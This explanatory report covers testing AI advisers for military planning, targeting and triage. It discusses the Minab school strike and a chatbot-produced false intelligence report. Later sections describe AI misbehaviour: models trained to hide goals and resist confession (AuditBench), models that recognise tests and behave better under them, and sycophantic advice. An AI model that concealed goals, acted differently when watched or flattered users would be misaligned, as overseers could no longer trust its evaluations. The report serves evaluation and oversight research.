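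Experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail items for the ten scenarios. Of these, 400 cover facts stated outright in a document, such as the declaration of the no-fly zone. Another 406 require the model to combine several facts. The other 451 require judgements that appear in no document, such as the need to keep the protection of civilians visibly separate from planning for regime change.

Of the 1,257 items, 1,100 are requirements, which describe something the brief should include. They carry a weight of 9, 5 or 2, depending on their importance. The other 157 describe specific mistakes, such as presenting an uncertain claim as a confirmed fact, and each costs 5 or 9 points. The score is

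$$S = \frac{\text{weight of requirements met} - \text{weight of mistakes made}}{\text{weight of all requirements}}$$

Suppose a scenario has three requirements, with weights of 9, 5 and 2, and one possible mistake that subtracts 9 points. A brief that meets the first two requirements and avoids the mistake scores 14/16, or 0.875. A brief that meets all three but makes the mistake scores 7/16, or 0.44. An empty page scores 0, and a brief that meets none of the requirements and makes the mistake scores −0.56.

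OpenAI's GPT-5.6 grades the briefs. It sees the list of items but not the scenario's documents.

### What the models left out

The best of the 20 models was Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which got 62% of the items right and had a weighted score of 0.57. The lowest score was 0.30. The 62% includes credit for avoiding mistakes, so a blank answer would get about 12%. Muse Spark met 59% of the actual requirements.

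Models did much worse when they had to draw their own conclusions. These are the combined results of the 16 main models:

| Where the answer comes from | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Stated in one document | 58% |
| Combined from several facts | 49% |
| Inferred by the planner | 33% |

The models were good at listing what the force must and must not do (72%) but poor at identifying what the commander would need to know for later decisions (31%).

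A keyword search classified about 60% of the failures as outright omissions and fewer than 2% as wrong or unsupported statements, and left 28% unclassified. Omissions are hard for an operator to catch, because a careful reader can check a doubtful sentence against its source but will notice that something is missing only if they already know what belongs in the brief.

The word limit caused some of these omissions. A scenario has 110 requirements on average, which leaves 27 words for each. In one brief on Cuba, Claude Opus 5 cited the table of partner countries three times but wrote only "willing regional partners", and failed an item that required their names. A commander with the table at hand might not have minded the omission. Many models also ran over the limit, and the grader did not see the excess text. Without the limit, the average score rose by about 0.10, and Claude Opus 5 moved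 from third place to first with a score of 0.70. But a real staff also has to keep its brief short and choose what to leave out.

The models made 27% of the listed mistakes, or about four per brief. The rate was 44% in the section on known facts, the highest for any section with more than one listed mistake. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest mistakes, at 3.1 per brief. Muse Spark made 3.5 but met about 11 more requirements. GPT-6 Astra would be the better choice only for a staff that considered one mistake nearly 30 times as bad as one omission.

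### How reliable are the grades?

To check the AI grader, four trained military planners graded 190 items from ten of the briefs. Their agreement with one another was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.42. Kappa measures how much more often graders agree than they would by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Two planners who each failed two-thirds of the items at random, roughly the failure rate here, would agree 56% of the time. At that failure rate, a kappa of 0.42 means they agreed about 74% of the time. The planners split two against two on 26 of the 190 items, which left 164 with a majority verdict.

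On the requirements, the AI grader was about as strict as the planners. Of 122 requirements with a majority verdict, the planners marked 73 as failed and the AI marked 71. They differed far more on mistakes, where the AI found 19 of a possible 42 and the planners found seven. If the planners were right, the models made well under half as many mistakes as the benchmark reports. The wording may have confused some graders, because a "pass" on these items meant the brief had made the mistake. Either way, the 27% figure is much less reliable than the figures for requirements.

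The ranking of the models is sturdier, since Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded every brief and produced nearly the same order. However, the differences between neighbouring models are too small to trust. The 95% interval for Muse Spark's score runs from 0.50 to 0.65, and the second-placed model's runs from 0.46 to about 0.63. With 1,257 independent items, the interval around 62% would be only about three points either way. But all the items come from ten scenarios, so the effective sample size is far smaller. Resampling only ten scenarios also tends to make intervals nearly a fifth too narrow. Comparing two models scenario by scenario would separate them better, and anyone can do this because Scale AI has published every brief and verdict. (The release also creates a risk of leakage into future models.)

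The benchmark's biggest gap is that it has no briefs written by people, because a planning team needs a week or more to write one. Muse Spark's 59% might therefore be better or worse than what a typical staff would score. Human planners would probably not reach 100%, given how often they disagreed about the grades. No one has tested whether briefs with higher scores lead to better plans.

Scale AI also has a commercial interest in the subject. In 2025 the Pentagon chose it to lead Thunderforge, a project to bring AI into military planning. In the same year, Meta, which makes the top-scoring model, Muse Spark, bought 49% of Scale AI. Muse Spark also ranked first when Gemini did the grading, which is evidence against grader bias. But both graders used the same list of items, so the second grading could not correct any bias in that list.

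Developers of planning tools often promise speed, as the Army did for COA-GPT. A fair test would give teams with and without the tool the same documents and time them until their briefs reached the same standard. That time would include checking the tool's output, because a staff that saves four hours of writing but spends five finding the tool's omissions takes an hour longer overall.

### Maven in the war with Iran

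The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. US forces used the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform from the software company Palantir.

Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that staff use Maven to plan strikes in a single program, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. Maven can suggest targets, help rank them and recommend munitions. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it.

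On the first day, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). More than 120 of the dead were reportedly children. The US military had identified the school's site years earlier as a Revolutionary Guard compound.

Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed human error. They thought the compound had probably come from a list of targets the military had built up over decades. Analysts had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the targeting database. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Reviewers would normally have rechecked the target in the last day or two before the strike, but without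 comparing old and new images they had little reason to doubt the record. On this account, more use of AI might have saved the school, because software can compare images quickly.

Reports in September, based on accounts from officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon inquiry, gave AI a larger role than Albergotti's March article had. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American coverage, lists flawed intelligence, outdated images and overreliance on AI as causes of the strike. An American analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

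The two accounts can both be true. People left the wrong record in the database, and misplaced trust in the software may have removed a chance to catch it. EconoTimes also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target. Maven could have done so even if the site came from an old list, since a program that ranks existing targets will also recommend outdated ones.

It is harder to tell whether the pace of the war contributed. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but staff could have prepared many of them long before the war, so that rate doesn't show how long anyone spent checking each one. Still, more targets mean more errors unless the error rate falls. If one target in 1,000 is wrong, a campaign against 13,000 targets will hit 13 wrong ones on average.

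Steven Feldstein, a former US official quoted by O'Connor, says that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible, and that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. The war was still going on in November. If he is right, Maven could have been accurate about every target and still served the wrong goal.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

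During the war, an American intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources.

Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) quotes their account of how it happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it up the chain of command.

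Military planes were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked more closely at the report. They discovered that the analyst had used an AI chatbot to produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and called off the operation. One source described the report as "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war". According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon declined to comment.

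The false report shows a weakness in the checking. Once the chatbot's answer was in a standard format, its readers apparently had no easy way to tell that it came from a chatbot, and they acted on it before anyone had verified the cargo. One false report isn't enough to estimate how often the chatbot is wrong, because outsiders don't know how many correct reports it helped to produce.

People may also check AI output less carefully than they should. Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school in which users of language models spent less and less time examining the results and relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong.

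### Which errors could a test have found?

Testing the AI alone could have caught only some of the errors in these two cases. The rest were in the data or in how people used the software.

| Error | Type | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot misidentified the cargo | AI | Test it on manifests of ships whose cargo is known |
| Military record of the school was out of date | Data | Compare a random sample of records with recent images |
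| Staff expected Maven to flag old records | Checking | Plant outdated records and count the warnings |
| Staff nearly acted on an unverified report | Checking and haste | Send planted false reports through an exercise at wartime speed |

The chatbot's error was the easiest to test for, because measuring false alarms requires only ordinary ships, which are plentiful. Ships carrying nuclear components are so rare that nobody could collect enough of them to measure how many a chatbot misses. If the chatbot wrongly raised a nuclear alarm for one ordinary ship in 200, it would raise about 50 false alarms over 10,000 ships, probably far more than the number of real nuclear shipments. A test on 300 ordinary manifests would have a 78% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and a test on 600 would have a 95% chance.

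But someone would have to think of this test in advance. An analyst can ask a general chatbot almost anything, and the Pentagon's January strategy aims to give leading AI models to three million personnel, according to The Jerusalem Post. Different parts of the government also use different tools under different safety standards. No one can test every use, so the amount of checking should depend on the answer's possible consequences. Before anyone boards a foreign ship, for example, a second analyst could read the original manifest and intercepts without seeing the chatbot's conclusion.

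The outdated record in Minab is a different problem, because a model can reason correctly from a false record and still reach a false conclusion. MA-Bench would not have detected this error either. Its instructions limit models to the documents they receive, so if those documents listed the school as a military site, a brief that repeated the error could get full marks.

A random check of the target list could have shown how common such records were. If 1% of the records were out of date, a check of 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one in 1,000 was out of date, the chance would be 26%, even though a list of 13,000 would contain about 13 such records. Random checks can therefore reveal a neglected database but can still miss individual errors, so staff would also need a recent image and a search of public sources for any site where civilians might be present.

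A small exercise could have corrected the staff's false expectation about Maven. If Central Command had planted 50 outdated records and Maven had flagged none, the 95% upper limit on its detection rate would have been about 6%, low enough to show that staff could not rely on it to catch such records. Repeating the exercise at 100 targets a day and then at 1,000 would have shown whether the reviewers missed more errors when they were rushed.

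Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This could help if the software compares old records with new images. The same exercise could measure how many planted errors the software catches, and whether reviewers catch fewer once they know it is checking too.

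## Battlefield triage: checking whose goals the advice serves

Planted errors can show how many mistakes a targeting system catches, but not which goals its advice serves. Past cases may not show those goals either, because two advisers with different goals can agree on every past case.

Suppose a power company asks two AI advisers how full to keep a reservoir. The first recommends whatever level earns the most from electricity. The second does the same, unless that level would create more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of flooding the town downstream. A full reservoir earns $20 million a season and a lowered one $15 million. In an ordinary season, the flood risk with a full reservoir is 1 in 10,000, so both advisers recommend filling it. After a very snowy winter, that risk is 1 in 50. The first adviser still recommends filling the reservoir, and the second recommends lowering it.

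If one season in 500 is that snowy, there is a 55% chance that a record of 300 seasons contains none. Both advisers would then have the same score on any measure of accuracy. Each clean case in the bridge example multiplied the odds that the tool was safe by about 1.009, but an ordinary season here leaves the odds between the two advisers unchanged, so the company would learn nothing from 3,000 more. It could tell the advisers apart by asking each one question about an invented snowy winter, provided that both answer as they would in a real one.

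### Agents that learned the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated this failure in simple games, using software agents trained by trial and error. In one game, the agent was trained to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and often ignored the coin. Training on more varied levels reduced the problem.

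*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why having the wrong goals differs from incompetence. Better snow forecasts would help an adviser that is trying to prevent floods but misjudges the risk. An adviser that is trying only to raise revenue would use the same forecasts to earn more, which might make flooding worse.

Standard training may contribute to the problem because it rewards good average results. Suppose filling the reservoir after a snowy winter earns an extra $5 million but carries a 1-in-50 chance of a flood that costs $5 billion. The expected damage is $100 million, so the expected net loss is $95 million. Averaged over 500 seasons, that loss is $190,000 a season, or less than 1% of revenue. Training that came within 1% of the best possible average could therefore produce the revenue-only adviser.

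*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies an alternative that minimises the largest regret, where regret is the gap between the result and the best one possible in that situation. In the snowy season the regret is $95 million, which would be hard to miss in training. The paper proves that approximately maximising the average allows an agent to learn the wrong goal, while minimising the largest regret does not. In its small grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust but didn't always find the ideal solution. A developer would also have to think of snowy winters and include them among the training cases.

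### How In the Moment measures a match

The reservoir company knows what it wants, but good medics may disagree about which of two casualties to treat when there is time for only one. DARPA (2022), the US military's research agency, announced a programme called In the Moment to study decisions with no single right answer. The programme's manager, Turek (2024), defines trust in this context as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm.

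The programme's experiments have three steps:

1. People answer triage dilemmas, and researchers convert the answers into scores for "decision-maker attributes", such as how much a patient's responsibility for the situation matters to them.
2. Developers set an AI system to a chosen person's scores. An alignment score measures how closely its decisions match that person's.
3. The person reviews decisions from matched, mismatched and unadjusted systems, rates their trust in each, and may choose which one to delegate to.

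*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of the second step. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 scenarios, each with answers that expressed a high or low level of one of six attributes.

| Attribute | What a high level means | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Following the rules even when that wastes time | 3 |
| Fairness | Valuing nobody more for their identity or past actions | 6 |
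| Risk aversion | Preferring predictable outcomes | 8 |
| Continuing care | Staying with current patients | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favouring patients who acted well | 12 |
| Utilitarianism | Saving as many people as possible | 21 |

The best model, Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, picked the high-level answer 49% of the time without instructions. When the prompt described the attribute and the desired level, it picked the right answer 80% of the time for high levels and 76% for low ones.

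A voting method raised these figures to 83% and 86%. The model answered five times when prompted with the desired description and five times with the opposite one, and the method subtracted the second set of votes from the first. Suppose three answers favour option A and two favour B under the desired high-fairness prompt, while all five favour A under the low-fairness prompt. A's total is 3 − 5 = −2 and B's is 2 − 0 = 2, so B wins. The subtraction removes the model's general preference for A.

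These results show that a model can follow a written description of someone's values, but not that it can match a real person, because the scenario's author decided which answer expressed which value and the researchers designed the labels to be obvious. The overall score also gives all six attributes equal weight, so the three scenarios on protocol count as much as the 21 on utilitarianism. Even a perfect score on those three has a 95% confidence interval that starts at 44%.

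Later systems use numerical targets. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a system in which a language model rates how strongly each option reflects each attribute, and a formula picks the option closest to the target. Suppose the target is a medic's scores of 0.8 for concern with patients' merit and 0.2 for loyalty to their own unit. Treating a blameless comrade first rates 0.7 and 0.9, while treating a stranger who is partly to blame rates 0.3 and 0.2. If the formula adds up the differences, the first option is 0.8 away from the target and the second is 0.5 away, so the system treats the stranger first. The calculation doesn't include how badly either patient is hurt unless someone adds medical need as an attribute.

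### Do people delegate more to a matched system?

The strongest results so far come from *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues. They recruited 75 military participants, mostly combat medics, and report results for 64. The four attributes were patients' merit, loyalty to the medic's unit, concern for personal safety, and willingness to leave a patient to search for others. When participants had to choose between a system matched to them and an unadjusted one, they picked the matched one 85% of the time. According to Kitware, 85% was also the target for the programme's second phase, up from 60% in the first.

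The delegation analysis has 256 choices, four per person. If each person's choices are somewhat correlated ($\rho = 0.3$), the 256 carry about as much information as 135 independent choices, and the 95% interval for the preference is 78% to 90%. The preference is therefore real, but participants had to choose one of the two systems, so the result doesn't show that a medic would delegate to either. Trust ratings also rose with the match, but the correlation was only about 0.23, so the match accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust.

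McVay and colleagues also report that the attribute scores predicted how people behaved in a freer virtual-reality exercise, including whom they treated and evacuated first. Without this evidence, the scores might reflect only how people answer written dilemmas.

*Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK's defence research laboratory (Dstl), describes trials in October 2025 that used a similar design. Medics reviewed the decisions of a "lead medic" whose priorities did or did not match their own, and learned only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI. Concealing this isolates the effect of shared priorities, but a medic who would delegate to a like-minded colleague might still refuse to delegate to a machine.

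Neither kind of trial shows what people do when a patient's life depends on it. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes logging what users hand over, inspect and take back. Someone who delegates a lot but quickly corrects mistakes may oversee a system better than someone who delegates little and checks nothing.

The question is becoming more pressing. DARPA (2023) originally planned to move from triage in small units to mass-casualty events. According to Kitware, the phase that began in April 2025 also covers cybersecurity and aims at delegation with no human in the loop. The system would then no longer be a decision aid, and no medic would be there to notice if its priorities were wrong.

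### The medic, the patient and the army

A decision aid that matches a medic perfectly can be bad for patients. *ALIGN* (2025) gives an example from a triage dataset, in which a thief has more serious injuries than the person who tried to stop him. The unadjusted system chose to treat the thief first because of his injuries. When the researchers set it to a high level of moral desert, it chose the other person first, citing greater "moral merit".

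Suppose the thief has a 60% chance of survival if treated first and 20% if treated second, while the other patient's chances are 95% and 90%. Treating the thief first saves 1.5 people on average, and treating him second saves 1.15. The matched advice, which treats him second, would lose about one more life in every three such cases, yet it would receive the highest alignment score and the medic would probably trust it more.

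Setting an army's systems to match each medic's loyalty to their own unit might also break the army's own rules. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded soldier before another. The systems could be automating a preference that the army trains medics to suppress.

One can defend matching on the grounds that someone's values have to decide when medical need doesn't settle the choice. Dstl's question about loyalty, for instance, concerned patients with comparable injuries. A model with no target still has tendencies, which nobody chose and may be hard to discover. People can at least debate an explicit target, and it doesn't have to come from the medic on duty. An army could set the weight on loyalty to zero everywhere and let medics adjust only the attributes on which its rules allow discretion.

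The operator therefore has to decide whose goals count before measuring alignment. The same question arises outside the military. In Flint, there was a dispute over whether to dig first where lead was most likely or in every ward.

### Finding the trade-off with invented cases

Once the operator has chosen its goals, it can test advice on invented cases, which need no outcomes. The most informative cases change one thing at a time. The reservoir company could describe the same season repeatedly, varying only the flood risk, and look for the risk at which the advice changes from filling the reservoir to lowering it. If the company starts with a range of 0% to 5% and halves it with each question, ten questions are enough to locate the switch to within 0.005 percentage points. The second adviser would switch at 0.1%, and the first would never switch.

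The company's managers should answer the same questions before they see the advice. They may disagree with one another, and no AI can solve that for them. They should also ask the adviser each question several times and in several wordings, because language models can be as inconsistent as Jensen and colleagues found them to be in nuclear crises.

This method finds only the trade-offs that someone thinks to test. If the advice also depends on, say, how a decision would look in the press, questions about flood risk won't reveal that dependence.

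### Advice that agrees too easily

People prefer advice that matches their own judgment, which gives developers a reason to build systems that flatter them. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, tested 263 civilians with no medical training. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the AI's triage decision matched the participant's own. For example, if half the participants gave a high rating to a decision they disagreed with, about 65% would give one to a decision they agreed with. Explanations helped most when the participant already agreed with the AI.

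These participants had no expertise, so agreement with them was poor evidence that the AI was right. Suppose instead that a medic is right 80% of the time when choosing between two treatments. If an independent adviser that is also right 80% of the time agrees, the chance that the medic is right rises to 94%. If the adviser always agrees with the medic, the chance stays at 80%, but the medic may feel just as reassured.

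A simple test is to ask the same question three times, first with no opinion from the user, then with the user favouring the first option, and then with the user favouring the second. An assessor can then count how often the advice changes to match the user's opinion. If it never does in 100 cases, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 3%.

An adviser has little reason to change its assessment of the concrete when an operator says "I think this bridge is sound", but good advice should take into account a stated goal such as "I would rather close a safe bridge than risk a collapse". A test that penalised changes in response to either kind of statement would favour an adviser that ignores what its users want.

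### Auditing models with planted secrets

An assessor can measure how well an audit finds hidden goals by planting some in models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users or being secretly loyal to a country, and then trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model without knowing what was hidden and made ten guesses. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

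| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and reports from simulated scenarios | 30.9% |
| Conversation and many machine-written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation and an attempt to shift the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The most successful tool, text completion, works outside the usual chat format, and a model may reveal things there that it would hide in a conversation. Marks and colleagues used it in earlier work on hidden objectives in 2025. It had success rates above 80% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also had the tougher training against confession.

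Ordinary conversation exposed deference to users in only 17 of 64 attempts, while the simulated scenarios exposed it in 41. An operator worried about flattery should therefore test long, realistic exchanges as well as single questions.

A clean audit is modest evidence that a model has no hidden goal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it has one, and the audit finds hidden goals 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance is still about 4.5%. Assuming no false alarms is generous, because every model in the benchmark had something to find. If an investigator must make ten guesses about a model with nothing to find, every guess will be wrong.

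### When a model recognises the test

All these tests depend on the model behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. Invented cases often differ from real ones, for example by stating every relevant fact or offering an unusually convenient chance to misbehave. A model can detect these differences.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that no finite set of behavioural tests can uniquely identify a model's goals when its behaviour can depend on clues that it is being tested. The tests can still find violations and show how a model behaves under the tested conditions. The argument doesn't require any intent to deceive, because a model that simply reacts differently to artificial prompts looks the same in the test as a deceptive one.

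Suppose a model gives harmful advice in 8% of real cases but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. The expected rate of harmful advice in tests is then 0.8%, and there is a 9% chance that 300 tests will produce none. In that case, the rule of three would put the upper limit at 1%, an eighth of the rate in real cases.

Something similar happened with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% in Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become better at recognising them. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, the rate was about 8%. This shows that the 0% could not be trusted, although the 8% is not an estimate of real-world misbehaviour, because the suppression was only partly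 effective and the tests were still artificial. In another case, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour, however. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models complied noticeably more when they had reason to think someone was observing them, and another in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. An operator should therefore measure how much recognising a test changes its own tool's behaviour.

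To make a test harder to recognise, the reservoir company could take the full records of a real season, change only the snowfall and the readings that depend on it, and send the case through the normal system among the day's other requests. It could also compare advice on ordinary invented cases with advice on similar live ones. A difference would be a warning, but finding none would be weak evidence about extreme cases, which might be easier to recognise as tests.

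### Reading a model's internal activity

If a model's behaviour in tests is unreliable, assessors can instead examine the calculations inside it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models, one to describe a model's internal activity in words and the other to reconstruct that activity from the description. A description that allows a good reconstruction must contain information about the activity, but the training doesn't reward it for being true or easy to understand. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model had recognised a test without mentioning it. Investigators that used the method were also better at finding the flaw in a deliberately misaligned model.

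Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that even individual neurons can help auditors find hidden behaviours in models that have had extra training. This is progress, because AuditBench had found tools that examine a model's internals less useful than the best prompting methods. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies attempts to get a high score without doing the task properly. Goodfire sells such tools, so buyers should want independent tests.

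Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic is investing in this work. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so overseers may learn less from reading their output. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect internal activity directly. Many operators couldn't run such monitors themselves because they use a model through its developer's service, without access to its internal activity. They could ask the developer to run the audit and publish how often the method finds planted goals and how often it wrongly flags models that have none.

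### How much testing goals deserve

A sceptic could object that most of the failures in this field have more ordinary causes, and that looking for secret loyalties takes time away from checking data. Watson for Oncology's bad advice on bleeding, the outdated record of the school in Minab and the false report about the Chinese ship can all be plausibly explained without a hidden goal. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes first among the things monitoring should detect.

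*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* treats this as a trade-off in which the case for delegating to an AI depends on its values, its accuracy and the range of actions open to it. Suppose one triage system shares a medic's values exactly but misjudges injuries in 20% of cases. Another misjudges injuries in 5% of cases but departs from the medic's values in a further 5%. The second is better unless departing from the medic's values is more than three times as bad as misjudging an injury.

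That calculation supports testing accuracy first in ordinary use. The case is weaker for a reservoir, where following advice that serves the wrong goal can be harmless for centuries and then lead to a flooded town. If many reservoirs use the same adviser, a wet year could also expose all of them to the same mistake at once.

The effort required to test a tool's goals depends on the tool. Flint's model estimated the probability of lead at each address, and anyone could see how the city turned those estimates into a list. The operator of such a tool can find its goal by reading what the developers trained it to predict and how the ranking works. Testing a general-purpose language model requires constructed cases, but asking it a hundred questions about trade-offs and flattery takes a few days at most, which leaves plenty of time to check the data.
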